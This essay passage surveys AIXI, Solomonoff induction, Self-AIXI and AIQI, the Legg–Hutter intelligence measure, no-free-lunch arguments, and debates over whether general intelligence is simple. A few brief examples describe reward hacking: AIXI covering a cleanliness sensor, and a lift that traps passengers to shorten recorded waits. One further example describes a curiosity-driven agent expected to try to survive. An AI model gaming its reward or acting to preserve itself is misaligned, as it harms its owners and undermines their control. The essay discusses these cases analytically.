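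Someone can accept every assumption and still choose differently from AIXI. The theorems imply that some utility function over outcomes exists, but not that utility equals the sum of the rewards. In the original two-lever example with $m=5$, testing the second lever gives a total of 5 with probability 0.2 and a total of 2 otherwise. This averages 2.6, against a certain 2.5 without the test, so AIXI tests the lever. An agent whose utility is the square root of its total reward satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions but declines the test, because its expected utility is 1.579 with the test and 1.581 without it. Savage's theorem likewise implies that a coherent agent has a prior, but not that it has the universal prior. AIXI's additive rewards and its preference for short programs therefore need separate justifications.

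### The reward comes from outside

In AIXI's equation, the rewards are part of the environment's output, and the agent has no formula of its own for judging how good a situation is. Hutter intended this because he expected that humans would eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and that they would want to dictate what counts as good.

The equation therefore describes how to pursue a goal but not which goal to pursue. If the rewards of 0 and 1 were swapped, the same equation would define an agent just as good at achieving the opposite. Hutter wrote that, apart from special cases, we know neither the environment nor the utility function in advance. The universal prior addresses the unknown environment, but AIXI leaves the utility function to whoever supplies the rewards, which is partly why its definition is so short.

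A reward for chess is easy to specify. To reward an agent for cleaning a room, somebody has to inspect the room or build a sensor. The hypotheses "clean rooms bring reward" and "sensor readings of a clean room bring reward" then fit the same history until the agent does something for which they predict different rewards, such as covering the sensor. If AIXI expects more total reward from covering the sensor, it will cover it, which is the correct action by AIXI's own standard even though it may be a disaster for the owner.

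### Replacing planning with prediction

AIXI learns by predicting, but it chooses actions by searching through possible futures, and it starts that search afresh after every observation. Catt and colleagues asked how much of the search a predictor could replace. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the mixture of environments, $\xi$, and adds a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which it updates on its own past actions. After a history $h$ it performs

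$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the discounted reward it expects if it performs $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The long alternation of averages and maxima shrinks to a single maximum, and everything else is prediction. Each choice is at least as good, by the agent's own estimates, as what $\zeta$ predicted. That choice becomes new data for $\zeta$, which learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next choice can improve on it again.

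Their main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's in every environment in the class, with both measured under the mixture $\xi$. This holds if the class of policies includes Self-AIXI and if Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the second condition means that its shortfall compared with AIXI is not much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. In small experiments with approximations of both agents, the Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two.

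The second condition is a strong one. Suppose that Self-AIXI faces the original two levers, and $\zeta$ predicts that it will always pull the first lever from the next step on, whatever reward the second just gave. The agent then expects no benefit from testing the second lever, because it does not expect to use the result. It values testing at $0.5m - 0.3$ and not testing at $0.5m$, so it never tests the lever and never discovers that it would have switched. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives a similar example in which a strong swimmer wants to reach another island but stays on the shore, because it is not sure that it would choose to swim once in the water. He objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". He has acknowledged an error in his own replacement theorem. The first condition is easier to meet, at least in theory. It requires a reflective oracle,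 a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device.

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, also uses no model of the environment. It directly predicts its return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. Its predictor is a Bayesian mixture, as in Solomonoff induction, but over rules that map a history and an action to probabilities for the return. AIQI usually performs the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random. Because the agent learns the true return only $H$ steps later, Kim and Lee use several predictors in rotation, each of which uses only returns spaced far enough apart to be known in time.

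They prove that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal. This means that, with probability 1, the value of its policy eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable from its current position. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount of 1% per step, the conditions allow at most one random action in 10,000 on average, and require predictions that cover 917 steps and at least 10,000 levels of return. The theorem also assumes that the mixture includes the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns, which again leads to a reflective oracle.

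AIXI has no such guarantee. AIQI has it because it takes random actions, not because it lacks a model. Kim and Lee add the same random actions to Self-AIXI and prove a similar theorem without the "sensible off-policy" condition. In the two-lever example, the agent will eventually pull the second lever at random and see what happens. This has the drawback that Catt and colleagues noted. With $\tau = 0.01$ and two levers, the agent pulls each lever at least once every 200 steps on average, even if pulling one of them is disastrous. The guarantee still holds after such a disaster, because it only compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation.

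In three small games, including a simplified poker, an approximation of AIQI earned more reward than an approximation of AIXI with the same computing time. The AIXI approximation can play these games optimally, but only with orders of magnitude more computation.

Unlike AIXI, AIQI can undervalue a good action when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee construct a task in which one opening move leads to a reward of 1 if the player follows it up correctly and 0 otherwise, while any other opening earns, say, 0.2. The player AIQI observes follows up correctly only 10% of the time, so AIQI estimates that the opening is worth 0.1 and avoids it. An agent with a model of the game could work out from the same record that the opening is worth 1 if followed up correctly.

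## The Legg–Hutter measure, and the view that intelligence is always specialised

The Legg–Hutter score puts AIXI's ranking of policies on a numerical scale. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter began with an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and replaced each phrase with mathematics. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

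$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for environment $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the policy can expect there. An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

The total reward from each environment in $E$ cannot exceed 1. This keeps the sum finite without a discount rate. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a rate, because every rate limits how far ahead an agent plans, and whatever the limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

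The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which can differ from how hard it is. An environment with elaborate rules is complex but easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter wanted to favour agents that prefer simple hypotheses about their environment, so they measured the complexity of the environment rather than that of a good solution.

### Two policies in three environments

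Suppose that only three environments exist. In each, the agent chooses "up" or "down" at every step, and at step $k$ it receives a reward of either $2^{-k}$ or 0. One environment rewards "up" and another rewards "down", and each has a 3-bit program. The third, an example from Legg and Hutter, rewards any action that differs from the previous one, and here it has a 5-bit program.

One policy always chooses "up". The other starts with "up", then repeats its last action if it was rewarded and switches if it was not.

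| Environment | Weight | Reward for "always up" | Reward for "switch after failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" pays | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| "Down" pays | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Changing pays | 1/32 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Score | | 0.125 | 0.198 |

When "down" is rewarded, the switching policy misses the first reward, which is half of the total, and earns every later one. When changing actions is rewarded, it earns a reward only at every second step, because after each reward it repeats the same action, which is not rewarded again. It still scores well above a policy that is perfect in one environment and useless in the others.

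Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, the chess computer, a very low score for the same reason. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to encode on the reference machine, playing perfectly adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to the sum. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it gets some reward in many simple environments.

### Why AIXI comes first

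The best policy for the three toy environments behaves like the switching policy for three steps. If "up" fails and "down" then earns a reward, it tries "down" again, because the environment that rewards "down" has four times the weight of the one that rewards changing. If the repeat earns nothing, only the third environment is left, and the policy changes its action at every later step. This increases its reward in that environment from 1/3 to 3/8 and its score to 0.199. An agent that knew its environment in advance could average 0.266, but no single policy can, because the first step is always a guess.

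AIXI, the equivalent policy for all computable environments, maximizes a weighted sum of expected rewards. The Legg–Hutter score is that same sum, so AIXI's top score follows from the definition and is not a discovery about intelligence. A perfect chess player would likewise get the top score on a measure that put all its weight on chess, and the proof would be just as short.

The case for the score therefore depends on the choice of environments and weights. Legg and Hutter argued that the score puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, followed by the table-keeping learner, a learner that also remembers the previous step, and one that also plans two steps ahead. But they thought people might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain deals with input from human senses.

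### Estimating the score by sampling

No program can compute $K$, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) avoids computing $K$ by generating environment programs at random. Short programs come up more often, so a plain average over the sample favours them. An earlier test took more than two trillion program runs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

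Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine, a language with eight one-character instructions, plus a ninth that writes a random symbol. At each turn the program reads the agent's actions and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded about one in ten programs because these needed more than 1,000 computation steps for a turn. They ran every other program twice, the second time with the sign of all its rewards reversed. An agent that acts at random therefore scores zero on average. Every agent also averages zero on programs whose rewards don't depend on the agent's actions, so no agent can score 100 overall.

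They tested six agents on episodes of up to 100,000 turns, using 10,000 sampled programs for all but the slowest agent. In the longest episodes, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, then one that tracks the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It did less well in shorter episodes, apparently because its richer model of the environment takes longer to learn.

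Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiment with new programs. The simpler agents scored within 1.4 points of the original results. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher in episodes of 1,000 turns and 4.3 points lower in episodes of 100,000, but Vadinský did not know its original settings, which strongly affect its score. Over 840 configurations, MC-AIXI averaged 47.5 in the longest episodes, with averages for groups of similar configurations ranging from 26.8 to 51.9. The lowest-scoring group planned only one step ahead, never reduced its exploration and used a long memory.

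Vadinský found that changing the number of symbols on the tape changed the order of the agents, whereas Legg and Veness had reported that it made no qualitative difference. In the published study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), he judged the test reliable overall but dependent on the reference machine. He also noted that the differences between agents were small and that the test might not be complex enough.

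A later result supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) compared Q-learning (from 1989) with two deep learning methods, one of them from 2017. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training, so the test is probably a poor measure of the abilities that distinguish today's strongest systems. Vadinský and Zeman nevertheless considered the test useful, citing findings that included large differences after short training.

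People may not do well on such tests either. Legg and Veness discuss an experiment by other researchers in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in small, randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than humans. When they read their own sampled programs, they could not understand many of the 30-symbol ones.

### The case that no intelligence is general

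If people struggle with randomly chosen programs, perhaps human intelligence only looks general because people meet a narrow range of problems. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the same is true of large AI models.

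Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people seem general only when judged by a list of things people can do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better. He is good at chess compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Walking is hard for machines but feels easy to us because our ancestors evolved to walk over a long period, whereas they never evolved to play chess. We rarely notice the tasks we cannot do at all, such as navigating by echoes as bats do.

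They answer Hassabis by separating what a brain could learn with unlimited resources from what it can learn in practice. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which they doubt, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They reject the Legg–Hutter definition for the same reason, since nothing with finite resources can feasibly perform well across all computable environments.

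Their case for using different AI systems for different tasks, such as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry, is mostly practical. AlphaFold made dramatic progress on protein shapes because its designers fitted the data, architecture and training to that one task. Training a single network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. Planning is intractable in the worst case, so a planner has to exploit the structure of a narrower class of problems.

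Part of this view appeared earlier in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. By that standard, a program that plays well after a million practice games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten. Chollet called human intelligence general only in a limited sense, and wanted to measure machines against it. Goldfeder and colleagues keep the emphasis on learning but drop both the human benchmark and the word "general". They propose building a system that can learn to beat humans at anything humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

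One of their arguments, that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks gives each task a share approaching zero, is weaker than it looks. This is true of an equal division, but a system could give half its energy to one task, a quarter to the next, and so on, or learn something once that helps with thousands of tasks. The Legg–Hutter score does not require an equal division either, since failure in any one complicated environment barely lowers the score.

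Recent AI systems also pose a problem for the practical argument. Genewein and colleagues' list of achievements by frontier models includes two from OpenAI: a proof that solutions can become infinite in a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Goldfeder and colleagues can partly answer this, because they count a network as specialised if it sends different inputs to different internal parts. But if "specialised" covers a single system that does both kinds of work, the claim no longer rules out much of what people mean by general intelligence. Fluid dynamics and operating systems may still both belong to the small fraction of problems that resemble what humans already study.

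### No free lunch

The mathematical support for the specialised view is the no-free-lunch theorem. In its best-known form, this is the result that no learning or search algorithm is best for every problem. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that needs only counting, using their earlier example of a function that takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. The function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the learner has to guess what it returns for 0.

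1. A function of this kind is a list of 19 values, each with 19 possibilities. The observations fix three values and leave 16 free, so $19^{16}$ functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion.
2. Now suppose that the value for 0 is also 0. That leaves 15 free values, so $19^{15}$ of these functions agree, or about 15 quintillion.
3. The count is the same for any other value, such as 9. Each of the 19 possible answers is therefore correct for exactly one in 19 of the functions that fit.

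With $n$ inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ observations, the two counts are $k^{n-m}$ and $k^{n-m-1}$, so their ratio is always $1/k$. The proof does not depend on how the learner guesses, so it applies to every method. Across all the functions that fit, a learner averages 16/19 of a correct answer on the 16 unseen inputs, whether it looks for patterns or deliberately avoids them.

More data does not help, because a Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all the functions will still give each possible answer for the remaining input a probability of 1/19 after seeing 18 of the 19 values. The usual advice for avoiding rules that fit the data by accident is to consider only a small family of formulas, but this does not help either. The family of straight lines has 361 members here and includes the rule "return the input". There is also a family of 361 cubics that fits the same data and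 includes a rule that returns 9 for 0. The two families are the same size, so only a prior preference can choose between them.

Ebtekar and colleagues test the idea that evolution gave us the right preference by considering a population of creatures, each born with one fixed function. Each day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. After three days of 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has a perfect record. But if the original population contained all functions equally, only one survivor in 19 will get through the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Natural selection can therefore produce creatures that generalize only if the first population was already skewed towards suitable functions. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that it was, because simple circuits form more easily than complicated ones.

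This also raises a problem for the view that evolution fitted human minds to a particular world. The fit to past conditions is easy to explain, but it would be useless in the future unless the world and the starting population shared some regularities.

### What the reply assumes about the world

In 2007, Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem assumes equal weights for all problems, while their score gives simpler environments more weight. Their weights had to be unequal, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot have a finite total. However the environments are listed, their weights must eventually shrink towards zero. But this requirement alone does not favour simplicity in any useful way, since the first billion environments on the list could still have any weights.

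Weighting by program length breaks the tie. If "return the input" has a shorter program than the cubic, its answer of 0 becomes more likely than the cubic's 9. The counting is still correct, but it no longer determines the average.

This works in practice only if the real world has the right structure. All known physics appears to be computable, and Legg and Hutter add that even if some physical law were not, a computable approximation would be very accurate. But computability alone is not enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Every function in the 19-value example is computable, because a program can store its values in a table.

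Such a table takes about 81 bits and, as with records of coin flips, almost none of the functions has a much shorter program. For nearly all of them, knowing some of the values barely helps to predict the rest. The reply therefore needs the stronger assumption that the environments we face are among the rare ones with short programs. Program length depends on the chosen reference machine, and how much that choice changes the scores is a separate dispute.

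One can also defend the weights as part of what "intelligent" means. When an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a longer formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter also imagine a game in which a stranger points at one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Saying "yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but at the thirteenth the stranger shoots anyone who says "yes". Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live, but "yes" was still the intelligent answer given the evidence.

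This explains well why we call some choices intelligent even when they fail. But it does not show that a high-scoring agent will succeed in our world, which is what matters to someone who wants to build one.

The theorem does little to settle the dispute, because it rules out only a learner with no preferences at all, which nobody in this debate is proposing. The Legg–Hutter score is itself specialised, since it gives more weight to worlds with short programs. Goldfeder and colleagues also need a weighting, because their goal covers only tasks that have "utility", a term they leave undefined. If chess, language and physics all contain regularities that short programs can capture, then a preference for short programs could help with all three, and a learner specialised in this way could still have broad abilities.

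A preference for short programs is enough to answer the theorem, which applies even to a learner with unlimited computing power. The argument from finite resources is harder to answer, because a real learner also has to find those programs in the time it has. It must try some kinds of program before others, and an order that quickly finds the rules of protein folding may be slow to find a program for handling laundry.

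## The case that general intelligence is simple because its ideal is short

People who think that intelligence is simple usually start with a learner that has no limits, and treat the searching that a finite learner has to do as a separate engineering problem. Yudkowsky (2015) introduced AIXI as a superintelligence that fits on one page of Python, and added that it "could tear apart a god like tinfoil". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thinks the only thing wrong with Solomonoff induction is its inefficiency, and regards the rest of AI theory as ways to do the same job faster.

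Hutter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Marcus Hutter*, that a single equation can describe intelligence. He thinks the equation needs no separate terms for creativity, memory, planning and knowledge, because an agent that does well in many environments must have them anyway. He compared this with the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. Those rules produce endlessly varied patterns, and a large enough grid can simulate any computer.

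Put together, the argument is that a short definition picks out an ideal agent, that everything we recognise as intelligent behaviour follows from what this agent does, and that whatever else brains and AI systems contain is there to save time. The last step needs the most support, since it treats everything that makes thinking affordable as secondary. (Some people who accept it also expect a simple core to carry an AI's abilities further than its trained values, which is a separate claim.)

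### Why a program that nobody can run may still be progress

The main defence of such definitions is the chess comparison in *unbounded analysis*, which uses Poe's 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that supposedly played chess by clockwork. Poe correctly deduced that a person was hiding inside, partly from the machine's appearance and partly because he believed gears could not choose moves that the position does not dictate. He had identified what makes chess hard, the number of ways a game can continue, but did not see that a machine could go through them one at a time.

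Shannon saw that a machine could, in principle, choose its moves by checking every possible game. The number of games is finite because a game is a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon put the number at about $10^{120}$, so a machine that checked a million games per second would need more than $10^{106}$ years. He then described a faster method that looks only a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by rough measures, such as which side has more pieces. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 depended on further inventions, including alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined. But these inventions sped up a task that Shannon had already described, and Poe could not have started on them because he had misunderstood the task.

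One test for this kind of understanding is whether someone could write the program if speed did not matter. A theory might define the best chess program as the one that plays the move with the most "ideal goodness". A programmer could write code to draw the board and read the opponent's moves, but would then get stuck because the theory gives no way to compute ideal goodness. AIXI does much better on this test because its equation consists of sums, maxima and a universal machine, all of which a programmer knows how to write, and the reward is a number that the agent receives as input.

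Solomonoff induction does not quite pass this test, because it needs infinite computing power and not just a vast amount. A sceptic who says that no possible machine could reason exactly as it does is therefore right. Poe was wrong about chess, because Shannon's less demanding program can run on a real machine. Even a machine made of brass gears that looked two moves ahead would have refuted him, though it would have played badly.

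Progress from having no idea how to do something to doing it on an ordinary computer can pass through several stages. The first is a method that needs infinite computation, the second needs a finite but hopelessly large amount, the third needs a computer the size of the universe, and the fourth needs a few thousand times more computation than we have. Shannon's paper took chess from no method at all almost to the end of this list. Solomonoff took induction to the first stage, and AIXI*tl* reaches the second. This is real progress, but much less than Shannon made.

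An unbounded solution can also be little more than a restatement of the problem. With unlimited computing power, one could sort a list by trying every possible order until one was correct. That program needs a test for whether a list is sorted, but it contains no hint of how practical sorting works. The unbounded solution to chess was more informative, since Deep Blue still searched a tree of moves. Hutter hopes AIXI will be similarly informative. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview he called it completely useless from a practical point of view, but he thinks it suggests what to approximate. Ordinary data compressors can approximate the shortest program, and the tree-search methods used in Go programs can approximate the planning.

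Even Shannon's perfect search lacks some chess skills. In a lost position, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so the search rates them all equally, even if one sets a trap. A good human player sets the trap, and so must LeelaPieceOdds, a chess engine designed to beat people despite starting with a piece missing. AIXI avoids this problem in principle because it treats the opponent as part of the environment and averages over the replies the opponent might make, including mistakes, rather than assuming the best one.

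### How many bits?

The computer scientist John Tromp designed a tiny programming language, described in his paper *Binary Lambda Calculus*, to measure program lengths in bits. Its programs can only define a function (written 00), apply one function to another (01), and refer to a variable (a run of 1s followed by a 0). The shortest complete program is 0010, which returns its input unchanged. A program that lists the prime numbers takes 167 bits. A universal machine takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes, about the length of a short English phrase.

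Justine (2022) reported a virtual machine for this language that can implement itself in 21.25 bytes (170 bits), but the virtual machine that runs those 170 bits is 521 bytes long. Every such count assumes an existing interpreter for the language, and the dispute over reference machines is partly about how much that assumption matters.

The universal machine is only one component of AIXI. A full specification also needs a horizon and an interface, which is a convention for encoding actions, observations and rewards. Tromp's machine grows from 232 to 355 bits when it reads and writes bytes instead of single bits, which gives an idea of how much an interface adds. By one of Tromp's bounds, a horizon of a billion steps takes at most 181 bits. Some large numbers take far fewer bits; for example, a 55-bit program prints exactly 65,536 ones. Hutter has also proposed replacing the fixed horizon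 with a rule that the agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, so a five-year-old agent plans for about five years.

The definition also needs instructions for averaging and maximizing, but none of this takes much space. A page of Python with 50 lines of 60 characters holds 24,000 bits, so Yudkowsky's allowance is generous. The full definition is probably not much longer than the rules of chess.

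It is less clear what this length describes. As Yudkowsky notes, AIXI would need a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, so his page of Python would have to call something that no computer provides. AIXI*tl*, the version that can run, adds two more numbers, the limits on program length and running time. Shane Legg proved that a computable predictor can learn to predict every pattern up to a given complexity only if it is about that complex itself, which limits what any short program can do.

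### What the length leaves out

Hutter gave the example of a library of all possible 500-page books to show how a short description can mislead. A short program can print the whole library, starting with a book that consists entirely of As, but a single interesting book takes far more bits to pick out, as does a single swirl of the Mandelbrot set. He used the example to explain how the laws of physics can be simple even though the Earth is complex.

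AIXI's prior is a library of the same kind. It includes every computable hypothesis but, before the first observation, no information about which one is true, so all of that information has to come from experience. A robot with an ordinary high-definition camera receives about 66 million bits per frame at 60 frames per second. In less than a hundred-thousandth of a second, it takes in more bits than the page of Python contains. Most of those bits are redundant, but what a competent adult knows would certainly not fit on a page, and the length of the equation does not include that knowledge.

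The length of the ideal also leaves out computing time. With programs of 1,000 bits, AIXI*tl*'s running time includes a factor of about $10^{301}$, which is larger than the square of Shannon's number. Much of a real system's length may come from methods that avoid this much computation, such as alpha-beta pruning in chess. The two sides disagree about whether those methods are details or the main part of intelligence, and the length of the ideal cannot settle the question because it excludes them.

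The short definition also leaves out the goal. Hutter described an engineer who rewards a lift for keeping people's waits short. The lift picks everyone up and never lets them out. When the engineer also counts the time spent inside, the lift stops visiting the top floor, because the trip is not worth it on average. Both mistaken rewards are shorter to write down than a correct one. For a household robot, Hutter would have the owner reward and punish it as it works, so the goal would be in the owner's mind rather than in the program.

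Some goals are short, however. Laurent Orseau, also of DeepMind, replaced AIXI's external reward with one proportional to how much the agent has learned about the world. Hutter calls the result a sort of optimal scientist and expects it would try to survive, because a destroyed agent learns nothing. A complete agent, including its goal, can therefore have a short definition, although nobody could rely on this one to do a task such as cleaning a room.

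### Training code and trained weights

A similar count is possible for working systems such as language models. A minimal program for training one is a few hundred lines long. At 500 lines of 40 characters each and 8 bits per character, the program takes up 160,000 bits, not counting the software libraries it calls. Training produces a set of weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. A billion weights, few by current standards, take up 16 billion bits at 16 bits each, which is 100,000 times as much as the code.

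Rerunning the training code with the same data and the same random numbers would produce exactly the same weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights therefore cannot be much greater than the combined length of all three. Any information in the weights beyond the 160,000 bits of code came from the data or the random numbers.

Someone who lost the training code but kept the weights would still have a working model, since running a network takes even less code than training it. The training code would be useless if both the weights and the data were lost. If the core of a system is the part that holds its abilities, then the core is the weights, which are very large.

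By that standard, though, AIXI's equation is not a core either, because AIXI also begins with no knowledge. The equation should be compared with the training code, and the trained network with AIXI after long experience. Much the same code can produce a model of English, computer programs or protein sequences, depending on the data. The dispute is about general intelligence, and that term fits the training code better than the trained network because the code stays much the same from one subject to another.

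This is the best evidence so far that a short program can do most of what the argument requires, but it has two problems. First, the code works only with a huge amount of data, which for language models is mostly text in which people recorded what they had already worked out. Second, a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, so some of the ability to learn is in the weights rather than in the few hundred lines of code that people wrote.

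### Momentum or fitness

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that intelligence has a tidy theory. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate that followed, traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to his September 2018 essay of that name. Ngo used the phrase for the view that intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness".

Ngo thought that intelligence was more like an organism's fitness than like momentum, because human brains and neural networks are both messy. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness, roughly an organism's capacity to leave descendants, is just as important in biology, but no simple equation gives it in terms of more basic traits. A thick coat helps in the Arctic but harms in the Sahara, so a full account of fitness would have to describe the whole animal and its surroundings. Ngo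 granted that people can handle many problems evolution never prepared them for, which seems to favour a simple general ability. But animals can also thrive in habitats new to them, and this does not make fitness any easier to formalise.

He argued that AIXI did not count against his view because it works by brute force. Every animal obeys the laws of physics, yet nobody would call those laws a simple and powerful description of biology. This directly answers the argument from a short definition and reverses Hutter's comparison. Simple rules can generate something very rich that people may still have to study separately to understand.

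The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied to Ngo, who posts as ricraz, that fitness does have a simple definition, the expected number of descendants, and that biologists have a mathematical theory of it. The fitness of a particular animal is complicated. Similarly, there is a fairly simple theory of which coastlines a planet can have, though nobody expects a simple formula for the coastline of Africa. The messiness of human brains is therefore compatible with a simple theory of intelligence in general. Engineers likewise learned to build aircraft that outfly birds without working out most of the details of how birds fly.

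This is a good reply, but if the simple theory is about all possible minds, it may explain very little about any particular one, just as a sailor cannot use planetary physics to find a harbour.

Kosoy also argued that Occam's razor should lead us to expect a simple theory of rationality. In Kosoy's view, people arrive at physics through rationality, so rationality must be more fundamental than physics, and fundamental things have simple theories. Ngo accepted that intelligence allows us to understand physics but rightly resisted the conclusion, because a tool for understanding something can be more complicated than the thing itself, as a microscope often is. Occam's razor is also a rule for choosing between theories that fit the evidence, and it does not guarantee that a simple theory will fit.

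Another participant raised the harder problem that better algorithms are often longer. The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps and only a few lines of code. Methods that take about $n^{2.8}$ steps are more complicated, and those that take about $n^{2.4}$ are much more so. If intelligence is like this, a mind that thinks fast enough to be useful may have no short description, even though the ideal does.

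Kosoy thought that either multiplication has a best exponent, with a method and a proof that mathematicians can understand, or the methods grow more complicated without end. For most purposes, Kosoy added, any fixed power of $n$ would do, and the schoolbook method achieves that. AIXI*tl* does not, because its running time doubles with each extra bit of program length, so the comparison is encouraging only if a very different algorithm exists.

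In *Something like realism about rationality*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt, about whether such a theory would be useful. He argued that engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates, through many layers of software, because each layer behaves almost exactly as the layer above it requires. An imprecise theory, he argued, supports only closely related conclusions, and he expected theories of rationality to stay imprecise. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, replied that biologists have built further theories on the concept of fitness, such as the explanation for why animals help their relatives. He also thought that knowing how to build an agent from first principles would help people predict, at least roughly, what a trained system will do.

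Ngo later wrote that he had come to hold something very close to the view he had criticised, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. But his objection to AIXI does not depend on his broader scepticism, and Kosoy partly agrees with it. Kosoy sees AIXI as only part of the foundation of a theory of intelligence, because the foundation should also include limits on computation, which AIXI's equation omits.

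## The objection that the ideal cannot be computed

No computer, however fast, can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no change to the definitions can fix this while keeping the predictor fully general.

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg writes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam objected that no numerical definition of "degree of confirmation" could adequately reconstruct inductive reasoning. Putnam required the rule to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could follow it, and he showed that no rule can meet both conditions.

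### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Take any computable predictor and use it to write a sequence:

1. Compute the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Write a 0 if that probability is above one half, and a 1 otherwise.
3. Go back to the first step, and continue for ever.

The predictor never gives the next bit of this sequence a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence, called here the predictor's contrary sequence, is computable. The three steps form a program made of the predictor's own code and a few extra instructions, and anyone who ran it would know every bit in advance.

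Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a 1 as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ ones in $n$ bits, has a very simple contrary sequence. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That brings the estimate back to 1/2, so the third bit is 1, and so on, which gives 101010…

One could patch the rule by mixing it, half and half, with a program that prints 101010…. The mixture gives an initial 1 a probability of 75%, so its contrary sequence starts with 0. That first bit eliminates the alternating program, and the full sequence is 01101010…, which alternates from the third bit on. A second patch would leave a third contrary sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that systematically adding many such programs makes the predictor far slower and still leaves some rival against which its regret is infinite.

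The same construction proves that the universal prior $M$ is not computable. If it were, its contrary sequence would have a program. Suppose this program gives the sequence a weight of $2^{-300}$. The regret bound would then limit the total log loss of $M$ on the sequence to 300 bits. But $M$ would lose at least one bit per step, and so at least 301 bits after 301 steps.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach hoped to justify induction by showing that it succeeds whenever any method does. A mixture of all computable predictors comes close to this, because its regret against each of them is bounded. But the mixture is itself incomputable, so it does not count as a method if methods must be computable.

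### Programs that may stall

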